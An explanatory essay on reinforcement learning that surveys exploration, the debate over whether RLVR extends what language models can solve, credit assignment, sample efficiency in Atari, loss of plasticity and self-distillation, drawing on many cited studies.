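DPO is a doubtful example of reinforcement learning, because the model learns from a fixed set of answers rather than from its own attempts. A second experiment matters more because it used GRPO, which does train the model on its own attempts. The GRPO encoder reached 53.9% on the photographs, compared with 52.0% for an encoder trained with SFT.

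The rejected answers help explain DPO's advantage. In one example, two nearly identical answers about a photograph differed over whether a baby stroller looked empty. That difference focuses DPO's training on one part of the image, whereas SFT also trains the model to reproduce the wording that the two answers share. Song and colleagues found that DPO's gradients were concentrated on the parts of the image relevant to the question. They acknowledge that the comparison would be fairer if SFT could learn from the rejected answers too. The thousands of questions also covered many different subjects, so no single feature was enough to do well.

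The encoders had already learned visual representations before this training began. SigLIP 2, for example, had trained on 40 billion image-text examples. When the researchers trained it on about 3 million more and then placed it in a new language model, the model's average score rose from 52.4 to 54.6 if the extra training ended with SFT, and to 55.6 if it ended with DPO. With MAE, an encoder trained only to fill in missing parts of images, the DPO version raised the score from 36.8 to 39.7. Using DPO instead of SFT added 1 point for SigLIP 2, while starting with SigLIP 2 instead of MAE added about 16.

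### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Reconstruction has the opposite problem from reward, because it makes an agent represent too much. Suppose each parcel also carries a random ten-digit tracking number. The number contains about 33 bits, eleven times as many as colour, size and wrapping together, and a robot that has to reconstruct every pixel must represent every one of those bits. Natural scenes are full of such details, such as moving leaves and carpet texture.

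These details can hurt an agent's performance. DreamerPro, a variant of Dreamer, learns to sort images into clusters instead of reconstructing them. According to the survey *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025), it scored more than five times as high as Dreamer when researchers replaced the tasks' plain backgrounds with real-world scenes. *MuDreamer* (2024) builds on DreamerV3 and also learns its world model without reconstructing images.

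LeCun wants prediction of this more abstract kind to provide most of a machine's perception and knowledge of the world. (He gave reward only the cherry in his cake comparison.) His proposal is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the representation of what it cannot see and leaves out the pixels. The survey *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* gives the reason as avoiding the need to model unpredictable noise. For a video with a visible part $x$ and a hidden part $y$, training reduces the error

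$$\big\| P(E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \big\|$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is a network that makes the prediction, and $\bar{E}$ is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. If the encoder leaves out a tracking number that nobody could have predicted, the error gets smaller.

But the error would be smallest if the encoder gave every image the same representation. This is another form of collapse, with a similar cause to the one in value learning, since the network again learns from targets it helped to produce. Updating $\bar{E}$ slowly and sending no gradients through it prevents this well enough in practice.

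Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) applied the idea to more than a million hours of internet video. A small classifier trained on the frozen encoder's output recognised actions that depend on motion, such as pushing something from left to right, with 77.3% accuracy on a standard test. Meta then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a model that predicts the effects of actions. Robot arms in two laboratories used it to pick up and place objects, although neither laboratory had contributed any training data. Each robot received a picture of the desired result, predicted the effects of various actions, and chose the actions whose predicted results were closest to the picture.

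V-JEPA 2 did all this without reward, but a person still had to supply the picture. The need for a picture fits Silver and colleagues' argument that prediction alone gives an agent no basis for choosing an action. The result also supports LeCun's view that an agent can learn most of what it needs to know about the world before it has a goal. But JEPA doesn't guarantee that a representation will suit every goal. If the owner of the parcels started sorting them by tracking number, an encoder that had learned to leave that number out would be no help.

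### Which representations are useful for other tasks?

Systems that learn from reward alone have learned good representations for particular tasks. AlphaZero's knowledge of chess is impressive, but DeepMind trained a separate network for Go. Moderate extensions make the representation richer and often reduce the training needed to learn it, though it usually remains limited to one environment. DreamerV2 was trained from scratch on each of 55 Atari games. The ant-like robot reached more distant goals, but still in the same maze.

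The representations that researchers reuse for many purposes come from larger systems. SigLIP 2 and V-JEPA 2 both learned from enormous collections of human-made material, and developers then adapted them to new tasks with comparatively little extra training. The Dreamer agents have moved in the same direction. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, presents Dreamer 4, which uses RL to learn its behaviour inside a world model trained on recordings. Only a small part of the data has to show which actions the player took, and the paper attributes most of the model's knowledge to unlabelled video.

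These systems differ from AlphaZero in their data as well as their training signal, so their success doesn't prove that reward could never do the same. An agent rewarded for as many different things as appear in a million hours of video might also learn to see very well. But somebody would have to provide all those rewards, and the agent would have to succeed often enough to learn from them, whereas a network can learn from the video without either.

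## Can reinforcement learning find solutions the learner never produces by chance?

An agent has to succeed at least once before it can learn from success, and it is very unlikely to succeed by chance on a long task. Researchers call this the exploration problem.

The simplest way to explore is to add randomness to the agent's choices. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, write that random search is often inefficient when there are many possibilities. They add that even an agent that gets frequent rewards can settle into a fairly good routine, and that finding a better one by chance can then be as hard as finding a single hidden reward.

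### When every attempt fails

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all $G$ attempts fail, because every reward then equals the group's mean and every advantage is 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write out what this does to the update:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = 0$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_i$ is the $i$-th attempt. The reward term leaves the model exactly as it was. (A KL penalty can still change the parameters, but it only pulls the model back towards an earlier version of itself.)

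If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. With 16 attempts, this happens to 19% of groups at a success rate of 1 in 10, 85% at 1 in 100 and 98% at 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 1,000, about one group in 63 contains a success. GRPO reinforces a lone success strongly, giving it an advantage of 3.9 and each of the 15 failures −0.26. But at a success rate of one in a million, only about one group in 62,500 contains a success.

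Dropping the comparison within the group would not help, because a raw reward of 0 also makes the gradient zero. A designer could give each failure a reward of −1 and use no baseline. The model would then become less likely to repeat its failed attempts, but ruling out a few wrong answers among billions provides almost no information about which answer is right.

### Montezuma's Revenge and Minecraft

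Montezuma's Revenge was for years a standard test of exploration. In this Atari game, the player climbs ladders, dodges enemies and collects keys, earning few points along the way. *Go-Explore* (2019) made progress by having the agent remember the places it had reached. The agent returns to a promising place without exploring on the way, then explores from there. Once it has found a good route, a policy learns to follow that route reliably by imitating it.

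Suppose a game has ten rooms, and an agent playing at random gets from one room to the next once in 100 tries. It needs about $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, tries to get through all ten if it always starts from the beginning, but only about 1,000 if it can return to the furthest room it has reached. This method depends on having a manageable number of places worth remembering. It would not help with a combination lock, where every partial combination looks as promising as any other.

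Go-Explore scored over 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge without any built-in knowledge of the game, almost four times the previous best. A later version, in *First return, then explore* (2020), beat the human world record of 1.2 million. The original method took advantage of the simulator, for example by making the game fully predictable during the search, which nobody can do in the real world.

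Minecraft is harder because players dig up and combine materials in a huge, randomly generated world, and must make a series of tools before they can mine diamonds. In OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) had an agent play with a mouse and keyboard at 20 actions per second. At that rate, cutting one log from a tree takes 60 attack actions in a row. An agent with a one-half chance of attacking at each step would cut a log about once in $2^{60}$, or $10^{18}$, tries.

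An untrained agent in Minecraft received a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. After about 1.3 million ten-minute games, or 25 years of play, it still had not learned to collect logs reliably.

The agent then learned from people. Contractors recorded about 2,000 hours of play together with their key presses and mouse movements. From these recordings, a network learned to work out a player's actions from the video alone, and it labelled 70,000 hours of online video for the agent to imitate. With RL, the agent now learned to build a furnace but not to smelt iron in it, probably because it was so unlikely to do that even once after imitation alone. After the agent had also imitated videos about the early game, RL trained it to collect diamonds in almost 20% of its ten-minute games, compared with 15% for human players, and to make a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%.

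A KL penalty that kept the agent's policy close to the imitator's was essential. Without it, the agent forgot the skills needed for later steps while practising wood-chopping, before those skills had led to any reward.

Baker and colleagues described such tasks as impossible to learn from scratch with RL. Within a year, DreamerV3 collected diamonds in Minecraft without any human data. Every agent that Hafner and colleagues trained with it found a diamond within 100 million steps, about two months of play. Other strong algorithms got as far as an iron pickaxe in the same setting but never found a diamond, so the learning method mattered.

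The two results are not directly comparable. DreamerV3 had a simpler set of actions and a setting that made blocks easier to break, because an agent acting partly at random can rarely hold a key down for long enough. Its rewards also followed a sequence of 12 items leading to the diamond, so people had marked out the route. (Its successor, Dreamer 4, went back to human recordings. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, it was the first agent to get diamonds without playing the game during training, using a hundredth of VPT's data.)

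### Do language models go beyond their base models?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. Pretraining gives the model a head start, as imitation did for the Minecraft agent, because many good answers are already fairly likely when RLVR begins. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR leads a model to solutions it would otherwise never have written, or only makes it more likely to write solutions it could already produce.

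Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ per attempt, its expected pass@k over $N$ problems is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[1-(1-p_i)^k\Big]$$

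On mathematics, programming and questions about images, models trained with RLVR did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

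RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After RL, the rates are 90% and 0.1%. Pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%, because the model was almost certain to solve the second problem within 256 attempts and is now unlikely to.

By contrast, training on a stronger model's worked solutions raised the whole curve, at both small and large $k$. Yue and colleagues therefore conclude that such solutions can give a model new ways of reasoning and that current RLVR does not. They leave open whether much more RL would change the result. *ProRL* (2025), as Cai and colleagues note, reports that longer and carefully controlled RL did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

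### What pass@k can and cannot show

A high pass@256 shows that repeated sampling can find a correct answer, but not that the model solves the problem reliably. A model with a 1% success rate has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Pass@256 therefore hardly distinguishes a 1% success rate from a 90% one, though the difference matters a great deal to someone who asks the model once and cannot check the answer.

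A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it. If it fails 256 times in a row, its true success rate could be as high as about 1.2% (at the 95% confidence level). Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even a program that picks tokens at random would write a correct proof given enough attempts. So the claim that a base model could already solve a problem is meaningful only if the number of attempts is specified.

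Lucky guesses are another problem, though they do not explain away the result. Answers to the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 23% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. In a set of school word problems, the base model solved 25 in fewer than 5% of attempts, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer came with correct reasoning. On the AIME, this was true of five out of six. The overall pattern was the same in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests.

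### Long solutions from short steps

RL can also make a problem solvable without rewarding a solution to it. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a problem with five steps, each of which a model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^5$, or 0.24%. Practice on single steps might raise the success rate for each step to 70%, which would raise the rate for the whole problem to $0.7^5$, or 17%.

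One experiment tested this with invented systems of algebra that the models could not have seen in pretraining. The models were trained with GRPO on single operations only, then tested on expressions with two to five operations. They became able to solve some problems that had been practically out of reach, and their success rate on long expressions closely followed the product of their success rates on the steps. Performance on some problems got worse, because RL maximises the average reward and can improve one skill at the expense of another.

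Wang and colleagues call the result a new capability, but Yue and colleagues could fairly object to the five-step example, because an untrained model with a 0.24% success rate would have a 46% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. The objection weakens as chains get longer. With 20 steps at 30% each, the untrained model would succeed about once in 29 billion attempts, more than anyone could sample. If training raised the success rate to 95% per step, the model would succeed 36% of the time. RL would then have found a solution the learner never produced by chance, by practising steps it could already sometimes get right.

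This works only if the model can choose the right steps. An algebraic expression shows which operations to perform, but much of the difficulty of a new proof is in choosing the steps. The probability of a step that the model never takes also stays at zero, however well the model performs the others.

### A few examples from a teacher

Cai and colleagues trained five models with plain RLVR and also with a method that adds a few worked solutions from a stronger model. For the second method, they first gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the ones it solved rarely or never. The stronger model wrote solutions to 20 of these, and the model being trained learned to imitate them before training with RL. They did this three times, choosing new problems each time. The table shows pass@256 in per cent, averaged over two years of the AIME and a set of 500 other competition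 problems.

| Starting model | Before training | Plain RLVR | Teacher examples and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

Plain RLVR lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, while the method with teacher examples raised it by 9.8. The average for plain RLVR includes a gain of 14 points for one model and a loss of 15 for another. Its effect on what a model can solve therefore varies from model to model, which may partly explain why researchers have reached opposite conclusions.

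Across the five models, 226 of the 538 failures before training turned into successes, while 38 successes turned into failures. It is less certain that the teacher taught new mathematics. The last model in the table had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, yet before this training it got only 15% of the 500 problems right on its first attempts. Such a low score suggests that it often failed for reasons other than not knowing the mathematics, such as running out of space, and a worked solution could help with that too.

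### Why the base model has to give good answers some chance

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a limit on how far a clever search can make up for a weak base model. Their measure of the base model is the coverage coefficient,

$$C = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model and $\pi^*$ is the policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty. If the best policy gives a correct proof half the time and the base model gives it once in a million, $C$ is at least 500,000.

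A learner may need rewards for only a few answers, even when it is so unlikely to produce a good answer by chance that it would have to generate a huge number to find one. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of 100 features of an answer. The rewards for about 100 well-chosen answers are enough to work out the weights, but the learner still has to find an answer with the right features among an astronomical number of possible texts.

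By the theorem, a learner must generate at least on the order of $C$ answers to find a good answer that the base model rarely gives, unless it tests a sizeable share of all possible answers. The KL penalty sets a ceiling on this lower bound. The proof uses a problem with only one good answer. The learner can keep sampling from the base model until that answer appears, which takes about $C$ tries. It can also adjust the model's parameters to try to make the answer likely, but the answer stays rare unless the adjustment points almost exactly the right way, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the number of features.

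The penalty limits how far the best policy can move. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.2$, no answer can become more than $e^{5}$, or about 148, times as likely as before. An answer that started with a probability of one in a million would reach at most about 1 in 6,700.

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs few rewards and, when coverage is good, a manageable amount of computation. It generates many answers from the base model but collects rewards only when two answers differ in a way that earlier answers have not covered. If the model can also represent the best choice at every token, searching token by token can take much less computation. For example, a base model that gets each of 20 tokens right half the time has a coverage coefficient of about a million for the whole answer but only 2 for each token.

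The theorem is a worst-case result for a simplified model in which only the last layer learns. It also involves only one question with a hidden answer, so the learner has no easier questions to practise on. The theorem therefore does not rule out the process Wang and colleagues describe, in which practice on other problems improves coverage of a hard problem before the learner ever solves it.

### Proofs that nobody had found before

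In late 2026, AI systems solved problems that no human had solved, including the invariant subspace problem. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every matrix has an eigenvector, and so maps some line into itself. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space similarly maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. An internal Claude model at Anthropic built an operator that maps no such subspace into itself. Its paper, released on December 2, is five pages long, as Antipov reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026). Go Check Yourself rebuilt the computer-readable proof, ran it through three independent checkers and confirmed that it addresses the original problem (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

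Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 160 years old. It says the proof is 17.4 million lines long in the proof language Lean and that six checkers accept it.

Some AI solutions to open problems are not new. Novaknown reports that of 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems that the mathematician Terence Tao had tracked, 14 were already in earlier papers. The AI proofs for two of the most famous problems in mathematics are much less likely to have been published before. These proofs show that systems trained partly with RL can find solutions that no one had written down.

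These results do not show how much RL contributed. Pretraining supplied a great deal of mathematics, and a system can also search for a long time while it works on a problem. Even if each line had a 99.999% chance of being right, the chance of writing 17.4 million correct lines in one go would be less than 1 in $10^{75}$. But a proof checker can accept or reject each lemma separately, so a system can keep the lemmas that pass and retry the rest, much as Go-Explore returns to the furthest room it has reached.

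Measuring RL's contribution to a proof would require giving the base model the same problem, tools and number of attempts, and a published proof may not include that comparison. If the base model failed, RL would have made the difference in practice, even if the base model had assigned some small probability to each step of the proof. Yue and colleagues' results cannot rule this out because they come from much smaller models and shorter training.

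### Help from inside and outside

Several methods make a first success more likely by showing the learner part of a solution. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) put two solved examples before half the training questions at first, and reduce that share to zero by the end of training. They tested this on Q, a programming language for financial databases that is rare in pretraining data. Plain GRPO taught a model to write valid Q code in 89% of attempts, up from 3%, but the model solved only 5.0% of the problems. When trained with the examples, it wrote valid code slightly less often but solved 26.3% of the problems.

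Those examples came from a bank of 50 working programs, so they brought in outside knowledge. For a set of puzzles, GPT-5.2 wrote the reasoning in the examples. With a different RL algorithm, the method lowered scores on two of the five kinds of puzzle.

Other methods get their hints from the model itself. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, train one copy of a model to split hard problems into smaller questions. This copy earns a reward if a solver given these questions solves the original problem at least once in several attempts. A second copy uses the questions as hints on problems where it mostly fails, and learns to give its successful answers without the hints. The only outside information is the correct final answers, which RLVR needs anyway. But the first copy has its own exploration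 problem, because it learns nothing until one of its hints leads to a success.

*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reuses an earlier RL run to help train a new model from the same starting point. In one of every 16 attempts in a group, the model from the earlier run supplies some of the tokens. It does so when the new model assigns a high probability to a token that the earlier model rates as unlikely. This speeds up the search and improves the final scores, but the earlier run first had to find successes on its own.

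Go-Explore's memory, DreamerV3's world model and practice on single steps also add no human solutions, so they count as moderate extensions when the learner starts untrained. Rewards for intermediate items, such as those in Minecraft, are a borderline case because they specify what the agent should find but not how to get it. Human videos, worked programs and a teacher's solutions clearly make a larger system, and they are the most direct remedy when the learner has almost no chance of taking a necessary step.

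All these methods search within tasks that people have set. Jiang and colleagues argue that a generally intelligent agent would also have to keep finding new tasks at the edge of its ability, because even a perfect search of a fixed simulator can find only what the simulator contains.

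## Can it learn from experience that is slow and cannot be repeated?

Researchers can restart a maze, a proof or a game of Minecraft as often as their budget allows, but much of what people learn at work comes from experience they get only once. A shop owner who rents on the wrong street may take a year to find out. By then the customers and competitors have changed, so a second year on another street would not test the choice under the same conditions.

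A late result is hard to learn from because it doesn't show which action caused it, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. Suppose the owner makes 1,000 decisions in a year, each raising or lowering the year's profit by £1,000, and then sees only the total. If good and bad decisions are equally common and independent of each other, the total typically lands about £32,000 from its average (£1,000 times the square root of 1,000). Turning one bad decision into a good one adds only £2,000, which is hard to detect amid that variation.

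An owner who could live through the same year $N$ times, deciding one way in half of them and the other way in the rest, could compare the average profits. The comparison would typically be off by

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the £32,000. Bringing this error down to £1,000, half the effect of the decision, takes about 4,000 years. A policy gradient makes the same comparison for all 1,000 decisions at once, but each comparison is just as noisy.

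A discount factor reduces the noise by giving distant rewards less weight, but it also hides the effects of early decisions. With a factor of 0.99 per decision, profit that arrives 1,000 decisions later counts for 0.004% of its value. Value estimates help more. For example, an owner who knows how much a returning customer is worth can judge a loyalty scheme within weeks by counting returning customers. But an agent has to learn such estimates from experience, which requires many situations similar enough to compare.

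### Checkable is not enough

Coding tasks are easy to repeat. A developer can remove a feature from a program and ask 1,000 copies of a model to write it again, each in its own container (an isolated copy of the program and everything it needs to run). Tests then score all the attempts, perhaps within an hour. The containers start out identical, so differences in the scores come from what each copy of the model did. A company could open 1,000 shops at once, but they would have different customers or compete for the same ones, and the company would have to wait a year for the results.

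In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argued in June 2026 that current methods can make much progress on a task only if its results can be checked and it can be repeated in parallel. His examples of tasks that can be checked but not repeated this way include building a business, winning court cases and helping a candidate win an election. Nobody can run the same election a thousand times with small changes to find out which part of the campaign worked.

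Patel's main evidence was that models had improved more slowly at using ordinary websites and applications than at coding. Developers can easily check whether an agent has ordered the right item or submitted a tax return. But a thousand agents can't practise on Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of popular websites instead, though at the time this took a lot of human work.

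Computer use is weak evidence for the wider argument, because other causes could explain the slow progress. Patel mentions that pretraining includes much less good visual material than text, and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. He also expects computer use to improve quickly once models can write accurate copies of applications themselves. That wouldn't help with his other examples, because a program can't reproduce a jury or an electorate. AI companies are betting that skills learned from repeatable tasks will carry over to those cases.

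OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks of different lengths without human help. From March to October 2026, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

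If a longer task were just two shorter ones in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, agents would complete only 21% of the longer ones. They did better than that, perhaps because they can correct their own mistakes. But researchers may also delegate different kinds of work when the task is long. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegated between March and October, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

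The rates also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that researchers still criticised the agents' judgement about research. These figures show how far agents can get with skills they already have, but provide little evidence of whether an agent could learn a new skill from a single year-long project.

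### From 83 hours of Atari to two

An agent that learned more from each hour of experience would need fewer repetitions. Progress on this is best documented in Atari games, which run at 60 frames per second, so 200 million frames is about 925 hours of play.

Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, compared how much play several agents needed before their median score across 57 games matched a human's. The original Deep Q-Network (DQN) had not reached that level after 200 million frames. A later version needed 70 million, and Rainbow, which combined several improvements to DQN, needed 18 million, or about 83 hours of play. Irpan considered this a lot of time for games that most people pick up within minutes.

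Researchers then set a much tighter limit with the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so this comes to less than two hours of play per game. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to beat human performance under this limit, with a median score 1.09 times the human score. DQN's median on the same games was 0.96, after 500 times as much play.

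The median hides large differences between games. EfficientZero scored 414 points in Breakout, compared with a human score of about 30, but only 97 in Private Eye, compared with nearly 70,000. It beat the human score in 14 of the 26 games. The benchmark also leaves out games that require advanced exploration or memory, which makes it easier than the 57 games in Irpan's comparison.

EfficientZero builds on MuZero, which learns its model of a game from rewards, values and the moves its search selects. With so little play, these signals were not enough, and MuZero's median score was only 0.23. Ye and colleagues made three changes to it.

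First, EfficientZero compares its prediction of the next situation with its representation of what happened. This comparison involves hundreds of numbers at every step, even when the agent earns no reward. Removing this comparison lowered the median score from 1.09 to 0.34, the largest drop from removing any one change.

Second, the agent predicts the total reward over the next few steps instead of the reward at each step. In the table-tennis game Pong, predicting that a player who stands still will miss the ball is much easier than predicting the exact frame in which the opponent will score. Removing this change reduced the median to 0.55.

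Third, EfficientZero corrects for the age of its recordings. An agent with little experience has to reuse old attempts, but the rewards in them reflect a policy that was worse than its current one. EfficientZero therefore trains its value estimate towards

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{l-1} r_{t+l-1} + \gamma^l V$$

where the $r$ terms are the next $l$ rewards in the recording, and $V$ is the value of the situation after them, which the agent calculates with a new search using its current policy. The older the recording, the smaller $l$ is, so the agent relies less on what it earned at the time and more on what it thinks it could earn now. Without this correction, the median was 0.84.

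### Paying with computation

EfficientZero needs less real experience because it uses computation to play imagined games. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) describes the same tradeoff in agents that, like Dreamer, train their policy inside a world model, where a mistake wastes only computing time.

Later agents have improved on EfficientZero. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended it to simulated robots, whose joints can move by any amount, and beat DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still named EfficientZero V2 as the best method on Atari 100k. *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) then reported new records on several benchmarks, including Atari 100k. Its world models predict sudden changes in a scene as well as the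 scene itself, which raised the performance of existing agents by 10% to 45%.

More computation can also improve sample efficiency without imagined games. The agent Bigger, Better, Faster (BBF) trains a large network on recordings of real play. At its best setting, it makes eight updates for every action, whereas DQN made one for every four actions.

Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five BBF networks side by side and averaged their value estimates, which partly cancels errors that the networks do not share. The score, averaged over the middle half of all results, rose from 0.84 to 0.96 of human performance, with about eight times as much computation. More computation helps only if it goes into the right part of the agent. A single network of roughly the same size as the five combined used 14 times as much computation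 as BBF but scored only 0.72.

These agents learn much more from limited experience, but they can still replay an Atari game. In two hours of Pong, an agent faces similar shots many times and can start again after losing. A shop owner who signs a lease may never face a similar choice again.

An imagined shop would also have to stay accurate for much longer than an imagined game. If a world model had a 99% chance of being right about each step, it would have an 86% chance of getting 15 steps in a row right, but only a 3% chance of getting 365 right. Wang and colleagues suspect that even the 15 steps DreamerV3 imagines may be too many, because its errors add up.

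Patel suggests that language models could do something similar by writing their own practice environments, based on what they have seen at work, and training in them. He calls this dreaming and considers it speculative, since the world is much harder to simulate than a game. A model might still simulate one part of a job well enough to practise it. For example, a shop's stock system follows fixed rules, so it should be easier to simulate than the shop's customers.

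### Networks that stop learning

Developers usually train a network, then freeze its parameters and release it. An agent that learned from a year at work would have to keep changing its parameters. Doing so may make it lose skills it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It may also make the agent worse at learning anything new, which they call loss of plasticity.

Loss of plasticity is easy to miss because most experiments end too soon. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) looked for it by giving one network thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to distinguish two categories of photograph, such as cats and houses, drawn from a set of 1,000. The network trained on 1,200 images from each pair and was then tested on 200 new ones. The tasks stayed equally hard on average, so a falling score meant the network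 was learning less well.

The network got up to 88% of test images right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which can only compute weighted sums of the pixels. Accuracy fell in this way with many network designs and settings. Some standard techniques for improving training, including the Adam optimiser, made the problem worse.

RL makes plasticity more important, because an agent that changes its behaviour also changes what it experiences. Dohare and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RL algorithm, to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk. They changed the floor's friction every 2 million time steps, so the robot had to adjust its walk. It learned well until the first change and then did worse after each change.

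PPO also failed when the friction never changed. The robot improved for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. Most of the network's units, the small calculations that make up each layer, had stopped responding, and those that still worked had become too similar.

A new network starts with small random parameters, which give its units a variety of things to detect. Training gradually uses up this variety. Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, keeps replacing a few of the least useful units with new random ones. It tracks the usefulness $u_i$ of each unit $i$ with a running average:

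$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's output and $w_{ik}$ is the strength of its connection to unit $k$ in the next layer. A unit gets a low score if it is rarely active or its outgoing connections are weak. Its replacement starts with random incoming connections and outgoing connections of zero, so at first it doesn't affect the network's output. The algorithm also exempts each new unit from replacement for a while, because it would otherwise have the lowest score and be replaced immediately.

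In one experiment, this meant replacing about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates, which was enough to prevent the decline in the photograph tasks. With the addition of a slight penalty on large parameters, the robot kept improving for all 50 million steps when the friction was constant. The penalty alone also helped, but it kept the parameters too small for the robot to settle on a good way of walking.

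Continual backpropagation counts as a moderate extension because it brings in no outside knowledge. The networks in these experiments were small, though, and in a simpler experiment larger networks lost less plasticity. A comparable study of large language models would be far too expensive. The tests also did not measure forgetting. One experiment never retested the network on earlier tasks, such as telling cats from houses, after it had trained on 2,000 others, and another kept training the network on all the old categories.

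### Learning a new task without losing the old ones

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025) found that RL makes a language model forget less than supervised fine-tuning on worked examples does, because RL keeps the model closer to where it started.

Suppose a model already solves a new task 11% of the time, 10% by one method and 1% by another. If the worked examples all use the rarer method, imitation pushes the model to use that method every time. The KL divergence from the original model is then $\log_2(1/0.01)$, or 6.6 bits. RL reinforces whatever succeeds in the model's own attempts, which is mostly the common method. The closest policy to the original that always succeeds keeps the ten-to-one mix of methods, and it is only $\log_2(1/0.11)$, or 3.2 bits, away.

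This advantage is a matter of degree, since Baker and colleagues' Minecraft agent still forgot skills during RL until they added a KL penalty. RL also needs a reward and many attempts, and someone who hires an agent for a week provides neither.

### From a week's work to the model's parameters

Language models can learn quickly within a session. A model that reads that the finance department rejects invoices without a project code can apply this rule immediately. But it loses the rule once the rule is no longer in its context, the text it has in front of it. On-policy self-distillation is a way to move such knowledge into the model's parameters.

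The method uses one model in two roles. The teacher has the whole session in its context, while the student sees only a new task $x$. The student attempts the task, and at every token the teacher shows what it would have written next. Training reduces the difference between their predictions:

$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

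where $c$ is the session and $y_{<t}$ is what the student has written so far. When the student prepares an invoice, it might give a 2% chance to adding a project code where the teacher gives 95%, so training changes the student a good deal at that point. For most other words, the session makes no difference and the two already agree.

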